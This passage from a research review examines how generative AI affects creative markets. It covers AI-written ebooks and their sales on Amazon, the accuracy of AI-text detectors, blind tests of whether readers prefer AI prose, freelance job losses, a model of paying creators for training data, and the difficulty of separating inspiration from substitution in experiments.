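Reimers and Waldfogel also studied incumbent authors, using all 479,650 books released in the eight narrower categories since 2008. They tracked authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 and adjusted for how output usually changes over a career. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. In the latest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that the incumbents' output of books without AI text held steady, so the increase came from books with some AI text.

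Judging by the number of releases, AI has not crowded out these authors, though it did crowd out human artists on Pixiv and the stock-image site. But there is no comparison group unaffected by AI. If romantasy was becoming more popular anyway, its authors might have written more books if AI had not arrived, and a steady total would hide that loss. It could also hide that some authors gave up while others wrote more.

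### Who gets the sales

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* examines sales, because release counts include books that nobody buys. The researchers drew a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and science fiction, released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher gave them daily Amazon sales figures up to June 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram and sorted the novels by the share of passages it flagged.

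| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

These figures cover pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. On average, a novel in the bottom row earned about half as much as one in the top row. The pattern doesn't depend on the 25% cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, the AI group has 24.9% of titles and 15.2% of revenue, and with a cutoff of 50%, it has 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

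The averages over three years also hide a rapid rise. Novels with more than 25% AI text had almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also ranked the sampled novels in each genre every week. Novels with any AI text went from almost none of the top 25 places to about 40%. (These aren't Amazon's own top 25s, because most of the novels on Amazon weren't in the sample.)

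A few AI novels did very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, and eight books under one author's name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon took its cut. But most authors who tried AI didn't become more prolific. Of 824 author names that released a novel with substantial AI text, 311 published more per month afterward. Of the 385 that released another such novel, 287 published more per month, but that group was bound to look productive because it leaves out everyone who stopped.

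### Dilution, and what can look like it

About 19 times as many of the sampled novels sold at least one copy in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but readers spent only about nine times as much on them. This could reflect dilution, but it could also reflect the makeup of the sample, which contains only novels released since January 2023. The sample therefore starts almost empty and accumulates older books, which tend to sell less.

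Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn $100,000. In the thirteenth quarter, the 1,300 novels then on sale earn $220,000. The number of novels has grown 13-fold but revenue has grown only 2.2-fold, even though novels still come out at the same rate and follow the same earnings pattern.

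The researchers' comparison of launch periods avoids this problem because it measures every novel over a 90-day launch period. Revenue per novel was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genre groups. Among novels without AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight. So the average didn't fall just because the sample came to include low-earning AI novels.

Average revenue per novel without AI text may still have fallen for other reasons. The people who wrote novels without AI in 2025 weren't all the same as in 2023, and if more of them were beginners, the average would fall without any established author earning less. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI reached that group later and less than any other, which fits the dilution explanation, but a boom in fantasy would have had the same effect.

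The researchers also compared genres and months by how common AI novels were. Novels without AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places where AI novels were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Part of the difference arises because there are only 25 places, so every AI novel that gets one pushes another book down the list, even if that book sells as many copies as before.

Novels with substantial AI text seem to compete most closely with novels without AI text in genres where more novels are in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like from a large selection. In those genres, novels without AI text had a lead in sales share that was 8.5 percentage points smaller. But genres differ in many ways, and the researchers don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

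The Fortune article *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) goes further than this evidence allows. According to its headline, AI books are "coming at the expense of paychecks for human authors", but the researchers measured customers' spending, not authors' pay, and describe their comparisons as observational.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that market dilution could determine whether such training is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. The authors suing Meta hadn't provided evidence of it. The Amazon sales data are that kind of evidence, though a court would still have to decide whether AI caused the decline.

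### How both findings can hold

Human authors can publish as many books as before while their share of sales shrinks. In a made-up example, they publish 100 novels in a year, and readers buy 10,000 copies. The next year they publish another 100, but 25 AI novels also come out. Readers buy 11,000 copies, 12% of them AI novels, so the human authors sell 9,680 copies, about 3% fewer than the year before.

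However, human authors can sell more copies even when their share of the market falls. If readers had bought 12,000 copies in the second year, human authors with the same 88% share would have sold 10,560, more than in the first year.

Authors may also take a while to react to falling sales. A novelist whose book came out in 2025 may have started it in 2023, and many novelists earn so little from their books that money can't be their main reason for writing. We therefore can't tell from steady output up to the end of 2025 whether authors will keep it up.

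The two studies also counted different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* |
|---|---|---|
| Books | English-language ebooks of all kinds | Self-published genre novels with at least some sales activity |
| Release dates | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word preview | Whole book |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text | More than 25% of passages |
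| Main outcomes | Releases, customer ratings, sales rank | Sales, revenue, sales rank |

One study found AI text in more than half of books and the other in a fifth because they cover different years and count AI text differently. The first figure is for 2025 alone and counts any AI text. Across 2023 to 2025, that study's yearly totals work out to about 40% of ebooks. The second study's figure rises to 37% of genre novels if those with light AI text are included. The 40% and 37% figures are close partly by luck, since a preview can miss AI text later in a book, and AI is more common in nonfiction than in most fiction.

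One disagreement is harder to resolve. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readers' use of the average book without AI text stayed roughly constant, while the other researchers found that revenue from novels without AI text fell. Perhaps only genre novels suffered, or authors sold as many copies at lower prices. Ratings are also an imprecise guide to sales. Their correlation with sales is only about 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, and Reimers and Waldfogel had to project six years of ratings for books that were sometimes only a few months old. They could easily have missed a moderate fall in sales.

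### How far to trust the detector

Both studies depend on Pangram to detect AI text. In testing, the version used on the genre novels wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Reimers and Waldfogel had two further checks on its accuracy. First, Pangram flagged almost no books published before ChatGPT, when almost none contained AI text. Second, if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, about two-thirds of books in late 2025 would contain AI text ((300,000 − 100,000) ÷ 300,000), which is close to the 60% or more that Pangram flagged.

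Even with a tiny error rate, a detector can wrongly flag a passage somewhere in a human-written novel. If Pangram checks 200 passages and has a 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. The 200 is a made-up figure, and real errors probably cluster in certain authors' work. Some novels in the "up to 25%" group may therefore be entirely human-written, but chance errors alone are very unlikely to push a human-written novel past 25%.

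AI text that the detector misses is a bigger worry. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested an earlier version of Pangram on short literary passages. That version caught 97% of passages from ordinary chatbots and never flagged a human one, but it caught only 3% of passages from a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's books. Anyone who sells novels written that way could be counted among the human authors. If such novels earn little and are becoming more common, they would also lower the average revenue of the "no AI" group.

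Like the adoption score, Pangram's results reflect wording and not ideas, so they don't measure the human contribution to a novel either.

### Whether readers prefer AI prose

Most people who buy an AI novel probably don't know that AI wrote it. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't pass this on to customers, and none of the 14,419 novels had a statement about whether it contained any. Warning labels therefore can't explain why AI novels sell poorly. Readers may dislike the books, or their authors may be unknown or bad at marketing.

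Blind tests remove the influence of an author's name and marketing. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programs in creative writing at leading American universities. The writers imitated acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and 20 sample excerpts. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work.

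The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, and the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. Many of those interviewed afterward said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

The 62% makes the preference look a little stronger than it was, because three writers judged each pair and the majority decided. In the 2025 paper, which appears to use the same writers' judgments, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that a single writer chose the fine-tuned AI for quality 58% of the time. If each of three judges has a 58% chance of choosing the AI, the chance that at least two of them do is

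3 × 0.58² × 0.42 + 0.58³ ≈ 0.62

So the two papers agree, but they shouldn't be counted as two separate findings.

Ordinary readers liked the AI passages more than the writers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues also recruited 516 college-educated readers through Prolific. Even before fine-tuning, these readers preferred the quality of the chatbots' passages to that of the human ones, and they chose the fine-tuned AI's passages 70% of the time. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge. This figure excludes the work of turning the raw text into a coherent book.

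Earlier tests found the same split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that ordinary readers often preferred AI texts, even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare, while critics ranked the stories of the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The paper models a reader's judgment as a weighted sum of a text's features, so two readers can agree on a story's features and still rate it differently. For example, an AI story might score 8 for clarity and 4 for originality, and a human story 5 and 8. A reader who gives clarity 80% of the weight and originality 20% would rate the AI story 7.2 and the human one 5.6. A reader with the opposite weights would rate them 4.8 and 7.4.

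Participants' explanations in the 2026 experiment fit this. Ordinary readers often said a passage was easier to follow, while the writers discussed voice, imagery and sentence structure.

These tests put the human writers at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had to imitate someone else's style instead of using their own. No test compared the AI's writing with Atwood's own. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a plot holds together for 300 pages, which is what buyers of genre fiction pay for.

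### Whether one book replaces another

*Know Your Author* (2026) found little sign that readers object to AI on principle, so honest labels may do little to protect human authors. Readers rated short stories labeled as human, labeled as AI, or not labeled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With about 250 readers, the experiment could have missed a modest penalty for AI. The effect of a label may also depend on the kind of writing, since people have rated health slogans as less creative when they believed AI had written them. And because readers were given the stories, the experiment doesn't show whether they would pay for one labeled as AI.

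The best-selling AI novels resemble what readers were already buying. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases covered 41.6% of the text of the 200 top-earning AI novels, 37.2% of the top-earning novels without AI text, and 19.1% of 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. AI novels with more of these phrases also earned more. This suggests that AI novels compete more directly with genre fiction than with prize-winning novels, though it doesn't prove that the AI copied any particular book.

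Even if readers like AI novels as much as human-written ones, the sale of an AI novel doesn't always replace the sale of a human-written one. A romance fan with a Kindle Unlimited subscription might read the AI novel in addition to everything else they read that month, but someone who buys a single thriller for a vacation will read it instead of another. Amazon's sales records look the same whether the AI novel was an extra book or a substitute.

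## What has happened to commissions, freelance work and jobs

AI can replace a person more directly when the buyer is a client who needs a specific job done. A museum that wants its catalog in Spanish needs only one translation, whereas a reader can buy both an AI novel and a human-written one.

Suppose a museum used to pay a translator $600 for 20 hours of work on its catalog. It could now have a chatbot translate the whole catalog and pay the translator nothing, or it could pay the translator $180 to correct the chatbot's version in six hours, at the same hourly rate. In the second case, the number of commissions would stay the same, but the fee would fall by 70%. If enough other clients want corrections, the translator can fill the other 14 hours and earn as much as before. Commissions, hours and earnings can therefore change by different amounts.

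### American artists' earnings, jobs and hours

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024, using a score for the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04, according to Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace an occupation, because the score includes tasks that AI can only help with. The scores also cover only language models, so they can miss the effect of image generators on illustrators.

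The difference-in-differences analysis compares changes in earnings across a continuous range of occupation scores. If ChatGPT had cut artists' pay, earnings should have fallen most in the occupations with the highest scores.

Employers' records, which cover payroll jobs, show that earnings grew slightly faster in occupations more exposed to generative AI, but the difference could be due to chance. A Census Bureau survey that includes freelancers shows a modest earnings gain in these occupations in 2023 that partly faded in 2024. The results for employment are less clear. Some estimates show weaker growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023.

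Hours changed more clearly than earnings, rising in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and staying higher through 2024. In an essay for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be experimenting and revising more without earning more from it. If so, their hourly pay may have fallen even though their yearly earnings held up. But ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can explain very little of the rise in that year's data.

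These results make a collapse in artists' pay before 2025 unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate loss. Makridis acknowledges in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that "the standard errors were high" and that the research covers only the early days of generative AI.

Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) studied industries rather than occupations and found that employment in US information industries that rely on copyright fell relative to other industries after late 2022. AI may have contributed, but Hollywood writers and actors were also on strike for much of 2023. These industries also employ accountants and engineers, so the decline doesn't measure creative jobs alone.

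An occupation's average income can hide a large loss in one kind of task. Suppose ten writers each earn $40,000. One, who mostly writes product descriptions, loses half of that income to AI, while the other nine earn 5% more. The average falls only 0.5%, to $39,800.

### Freelance sites after ChatGPT

Losses in a single task are easier to see on freelance sites, where clients hire people for short, specific jobs. Clients can also stop hiring without laying anyone off, so any effect of AI should appear sooner.

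*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers whose work was less exposed to AI. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, those offering design and art got 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less, by the same comparison. The average freelancer in the data made about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10 a month.

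Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found much larger declines in job posts on a leading freelance site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%.

The two studies' results differ partly because one counted jobs per freelancer and the other counted posts. Hui and colleagues had data only on people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. For example, 50 freelancers might each do two jobs a month. If clients then post 80 jobs instead of 100 and nine freelancers close their accounts, the remaining 41 do about 1.95 jobs each. Jobs per freelancer fall by only 2.4%, even though the total number of jobs has fallen by a fifth.

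### Which tasks lost the most work

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. It classes skills as substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do the job about as well as an expert, and as complementary if the job still needed an expert but AI could at least halve the expert's time. The remaining skills serve as the comparison group.

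After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, fell by 24% relative to the comparison group. Much of that gap arose because posts in the comparison group grew by 17%. The number of posts for substitutable skills fell by about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues report a 7% fall, but they added the two percentages instead of multiplying. The 24% figure is a good estimate of AI's effect only if demand for writing and translation would also have grown by 17% without AI.

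| Type of job | Change in posts relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
| Real-estate writing | −52% |
| Translation of Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | No significant fall |
| Machine learning | about +25% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

The estimates for individual job types are rough, and demand for some of them may already have been changing before ChatGPT. A modest fall in fiction work could easily have gone undetected. Fiction jobs on a freelance site are commissions, so the result doesn't apply to novelists who sell their own books.

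The decline occurred mainly in substitutable jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in longer jobs. Applicants per post for substitutable skills rose by about 22% relative to the comparison group, mostly because there were fewer posts. Clients' budgets for these jobs fell by about 12%, though that could be due to chance.

Demand for skills that complement generative AI didn't change significantly overall. The large gains were in building chatbots and other AI systems, so they do little to help copywriters who have lost blog work and can't program.

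### Whether the decline lasted

Those studies cover ChatGPT's first year at most, and AI models have improved a lot since then. Newer data from Upwork show that the decline has continued and grown. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracked 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for translation, the kind of work most exposed to AI, fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure over the whole period after ChatGPT's release. In the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6%.

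The fall in contracts is probably larger than these percentages. Siddiq and Zhang added one to each freelancer's number of contracts before taking logarithms, because more than half of the quarterly counts were zero. For someone who had two contracts a quarter, an estimated 7% fall therefore means losing 7% of three, or 0.21 contracts, which is about 10% of their contracts.

The estimates come from a line fitted across all kinds of work on Upwork, including accounting and software, so they aren't separate measurements for translators. The comparison may also understate the damage to writing and translation, because the exposure scores don't cover image generators. Photography scores 0.02 and so counts as almost unexposed, although many photographers say they have lost work to AI.

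Spending records also show companies moving away from freelance sites. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, which handles other businesses' card and bill payments. The sample was businesses that had paid for work through freelance sites in both of the first two quarters of 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of them spent nothing on such sites. Freelance sites' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

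Businesses that had relied most on freelance sites cut their spending there the most. For each dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on AI, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. The 3-cent figure leaves out employees' time using AI, so it doesn't show that AI did a dollar's worth of work for 3 cents.

Some of the decline would probably have happened without AI. Stevens selected businesses because they were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some of them must have finished their projects. The heaviest users also had the most room to cut back, and their spending had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022. The records don't show what kind of work the freelancers did, so a company that replaced a programmer looks the same as one that replaced an illustrator.

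### Beginners and experienced freelancers

Experience doesn't seem to have protected freelancers. Hui and colleagues found that those with stronger records or higher rates lost at least as much work as others, and they report suggestive evidence that top freelancers lost more. Their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, is firmer and calls the losses "especially pronounced" among experienced freelancers.

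The newer Upwork data show a similar pattern. Before ChatGPT, freelancers whose profiles showed strong skills, experience and reviews were in much greater demand than others. Their lead then shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10% more in the last four quarters. In those quarters, demand also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization. If clients expect AI to make everyone's work similar, they have less reason to pay extra for an expert.

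That doesn't necessarily mean beginners benefited. They tend to charge less and have few reviews, but a freelancer who charges little isn't necessarily new. Siddiq and Zhang also included only people who had started at least one contract in 2022, which leaves out anyone who joined the site later.

There is some evidence that beginners have fewer openings. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts seeking novices in complementary skills fell by about 15% relative to the comparison group, while posts for more experienced people did not change significantly. They suggest that a company's junior staff can now use AI to do work that once went to novice freelancers. In substitutable skills, novices and veterans lost similar shares of posts.

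Beginners who lose small jobs can also lose future work. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research showing that building a reputation early can lead to more work later. A new copywriter who would have written an "about us" page for $50 loses both the fee and a review that might have helped them get the next job. The decline was in short jobs, so AI may be removing a common way into the profession.

Outside freelancing, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell sharply relative to that of older workers, according to Stevens's summary. The study wasn't specifically about creative work. A more direct test would be to count how many people get a first paid job in illustration or copywriting each year, and how many of them get a second.

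### Why fewer posts need not mean less creative work

A company may keep publishing its blog while posting fewer freelance jobs. An employee might write the posts with a chatbot, or the company might replace five short jobs with one long contract. Teutloff and colleagues interpret the smaller decline in longer projects as a shift of this kind, though their data don't show whether the same clients made the switch.

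Counts of job posts don't show how losing commissions affects freelancers' own creative work. A copywriter with fewer commissions may have more time to write a novel, or may no longer be able to afford to write one, since many novelists rely on such work to pay the bills.

### How paying for training data could increase displacement

One proposed remedy for creators' losses is to make companies pay for the work they use to train AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which such payments lead AI to replace more of creators' sales but leave them better off.

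In the model, two artists sell pictures through the same site. Each buyer wants one picture and will pay more for a style closer to their own taste. The site also sells AI pictures, which can match any taste exactly because the site trained its AI on both artists' work. The site sets one price for the artists' pictures and another for the AI's. An artist who can't cover her costs leaves the site and withdraws her training data, which makes the AI worse.

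The table converts an example from the paper into dollars, with 1,000 potential buyers. Each artist gets 30% of the revenue from her own pictures. When the site pays for training data, the artists also split 30% of the revenue from AI pictures equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an artist's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
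| Weaker artist's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger artist's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker artist's income before costs | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger artist's income before costs | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Site's share of revenue | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Value to buyers beyond what they pay | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without payment for data, the weaker artist has to cover her $516 in costs by selling pictures. The site needs her training data, so it keeps the price of the artists' pictures low enough for her to sell 49 of them, because she would leave if it were any higher.

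With payment for data, the weaker artist's share of AI revenue easily covers her costs, so the site no longer has to protect her sales. It raises the price of both artists' pictures to $62.50. Nobody would pay more than $40 for the weaker artist's pictures, so she sells none, and most of the stronger artist's customers also switch to AI. The site prefers this because it keeps 70% of every sale under this arrangement, and an AI picture brings in $55 instead of $35.10. The AI is no better or cheaper than it was without the payments.

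The weaker artist now earns nearly 15 times as much, all of it from supplying training data. Buyers lose nearly all the bargains they used to get. The site loses about $4,000, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. As AI improves, both artists earn more from their data, until eventually every sale is of AI-generated work.

The result depends on whether artists can take their data with them when they leave. If the site can keep using their old pictures forever, it has less reason to protect artists' sales, even when it doesn't pay for data. A real site also has thousands of artists, and losing one would hardly affect its AI, so it may not be protecting anyone's sales.

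Luo and colleagues also find that if the site paid artists according to how much their pictures improved the AI, an artist whose pictures added little might not cover her costs. They treat the quality of each artist's work as fixed, and leave open whether artists who live on training payments would keep making new pictures.

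## Why the two effects are hard to tell apart in data

Suppose a novelist releases 14 books in a year, 10 written alone and 4 with AI. Whether AI displaced any of the novelist's own work depends on how many books they would have written that year without it.

| Books the novelist would have written without AI | Extra books because of AI | The novelist's own books displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 |
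| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 |

The novelist's sales page shows the same 14 books in all three cases. Working with AI may also have given the novelist the time or enthusiasm to write two more books of their own, when they would otherwise have written only eight. In that case, even some of the books with no AI text are a result of inspiration.

Established authors on Amazon are a real example of this. Their total output rose while their output without AI text held steady. Reimers and Waldfogel's result fits the top row of the table best, but one of the lower rows could be correct if these authors would have written more even without AI.

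### An experiment that logged every request

Records of what people ask AI to do contain more information than counts of finished works. Atzori and colleagues in Venice made the most direct attempt to separate the two effects using such records. They asked 360 people, mostly economics students, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do it just by thinking. The researchers gave a random 212 of them a ChatGPT window and logged every message. Four outside readers, who didn't know that anyone had used AI, rated each text's creativity out of 10.

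Texts by people with access to AI averaged about 6.1, compared with 5.7 for texts by people without it. Since access was assigned at random, AI probably caused most or all of this gap. About 77% of those with access used the AI. If access made no difference to people who didn't use the AI, the average gain among those who did was 0.4 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.5 points.

Random access alone can't show whether people gained from the AI's ideas or from its sentences. To find out, Atzori and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. They looked only at the 212 people with access and measured two things:

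- **Idea request** is 1 if a person asked the AI for an idea at least once, as about 43% did, and 0 otherwise.
- **Similarity** is the mediator. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words in the finished text overlap with everything the AI wrote to that person.

The model has two equations, which also adjust for other factors such as the number of messages a person sent:

similarity = 0.303 × idea request + other factors

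score = 0.848 × similarity + 0.188 × idea request + other factors

In the first equation, asking for an idea raises similarity by 0.303. In the second, each point of similarity raises the score by 0.848. The indirect effect is therefore 0.303 × 0.848 ≈ 0.257 points. The direct effect, which doesn't pass through similarity, is 0.188 points and is not statistically significant. The total is about 0.44 points, of which 58% is indirect.

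Atzori and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps people develop and express ideas, and that asking it for an idea does little by itself. If so, much of the gain came from AI wording that replaced the writer's own.

### Why the Venice result is inconclusive

The estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about −0.28 to 0.65, so asking for an idea could have no direct effect or one larger than the estimated total effect. The interval for the indirect effect runs from about −0.01 to 0.52, which just includes zero. Atzori and colleagues describe the indirect effect as significant, and it is in three of their four versions of the model, but not in this one.

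Participants also chose whether to ask for ideas and how much of the AI's text to use. Those with more books at home were less likely to ask. Asking for ideas will look less useful than it is if well-read students also write better, or more useful if the keenest participants asked more and also worked harder. The study also found that scores rose with the number of messages up to about eight and then fell. The extra messages may not have caused the fall, since people whose writing was going badly may have kept asking for help.

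Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what causal mediation analysis has to assume. The treatment must be as good as random, and so must the mediator among people who received the same treatment. They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment that randomly assigned students to see a news report presenting a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The experimenters wanted to know whether worries about public order explained the students' tolerance of the Klan. But a student's politics, which no experiment can randomize, could affect both the worry and the tolerance.

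Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, likewise warns that the assumption about the mediator is often implausible when an experiment hasn't randomized the mediator. The Venice analysis provides weaker evidence than the Klan experiment because, among the 212 people with AI, neither the idea requests nor the similarity was randomly assigned.

Researchers can't confirm the assumption from the data, so Imai and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result would change if an unmeasured trait, such as ambition, affected both the mediator and the outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) drops the assumption about the mediator and calculates a range of possible effects instead.

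Similarity is also a poor measure of substitution. It compares single words, so someone who borrows the AI's idea of a library of lost smells will share "library" and "smells" with it even if they write every sentence themselves. The model would then count some of the idea's benefit as a benefit of the AI's wording. About 49 of the 212 people never sent a message, so their similarity is zero by definition. The results therefore partly compare people who used AI with people who didn't, though adjusting for the number of messages should reduce this problem.

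The similarity score counts the writer's own words if the AI repeats them, whereas the adoption score counts words from a prompt as the writer's. In an appendix, Atzori and colleagues count the keywords in each finished text by who introduced them first. Each keyword from the AI raised similarity by 0.134 and each keyword from the writer raised it by 0.116, so it is hard to tell from a high similarity score whose words they were.

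In that version of the model, people whose texts had more keywords from the AI got higher scores. Zhu and Zou, who devised the keyword measure, found the opposite in a similar laboratory experiment.

### Assigning each kind of help separately

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning some people help with ideas and others help with sentences. In a pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Korean undergraduates write argumentative essays with AI help on ideas, on sentences, on the whole process or not at all. Students' confidence in their own writing rose among those who had help with ideas and fell among those who had help with sentences. These results are exploratory and don't show which kind of help produced better essays.

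Even a large experiment of this kind might not divide the gain neatly. The average scores below are invented.

| | No help with sentences | Help with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No help with ideas | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Help with ideas | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Help with ideas alone adds 0.2 points, and help with sentences alone adds 0.3. Help with both adds 1.0, so half of that gain appears only when people have both kinds of help, and it can't be correctly assigned to ideas or to sentences.

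### Hidden use

In an online experiment, people in the group without AI can open a chatbot in another window. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants may paste a study's instructions into ChatGPT to save effort, write more fluently or earn more.

If AI raises scores by 0.4 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, that group's average rises by 0.1, and the measured gain is only 0.3. Secret use can also make the control group's texts more alike. Experiments will therefore tend to underestimate both the gain in quality and the loss of diversity. A supervised laboratory like the one in Venice makes secret use harder.

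AI-generated ideas are harder to detect in market data than AI-generated wording. Kim and colleagues therefore call their count of AI users on Pixiv a lower bound. Amazon's records have a similar gap because Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text but not AI assistance.

Work that AI inspired often counts as purely human, which makes the inspiration effect look smaller than it is. If people pass off AI-made work as their own, human output looks larger than it is, so the substitution effect also looks too small.

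### Selection

The direction of selection bias depends on who adopts AI. In the narrower Amazon categories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied, more than 40% of new authors' books released from 2023 to 2025 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of returning authors' books. Because less successful authors used AI more, simply comparing AI books with other books makes AI's effect on a book look worse than it is.

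Simply comparing the output of Pixiv creators who adopted AI with that of creators who didn't would have overstated AI's benefit. The few incumbent creators who adopted AI had posted more often than others before adopting it, and they had joined the site more recently.

### Both effects in the same text

A person can greatly improve an AI-drafted story just by deleting a dull subplot. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), which covers 333 people and 427 stories across two studies, suggests that this kind of contribution is common. One of the studies compares stories that only people worked on with stories that only AI agents worked on. People more often removed or substantially changed parts of a story, while the AI agents tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it.

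For example, an AI might draft a 1,000-word story about a stolen painting. A writer then cuts a 300-word romance and adds a 35-word ending that reveals the narrator as the thief. About 95% of the remaining words are the AI's (700 ÷ 735), but the writer has changed what the story is about. A measure based on wording would greatly underestimate the human contribution. Such measures can also overestimate it by missing ideas borrowed from the AI, so the overall direction of the bias is unknown.

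The new ending might also be a case of inspiration if a line in the draft made the writer suspect the narrator. The AI's description of the museum might have replaced one the writer would have enjoyed writing. Readers who rate the story judge the combined result and can't separate the two effects.

### Spillovers to the comparison group

People who use AI can affect people who don't. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) considers whether researchers who write with AI also change how their co-authors work. If some of those co-authors become more productive and are in the comparison group, the study will underestimate AI's benefit. Leaving out everyone who has worked with an AI user creates a different problem, because the remaining authors are probably less well connected. Novelists who share an editor or a writing group could influence one another in the same way.

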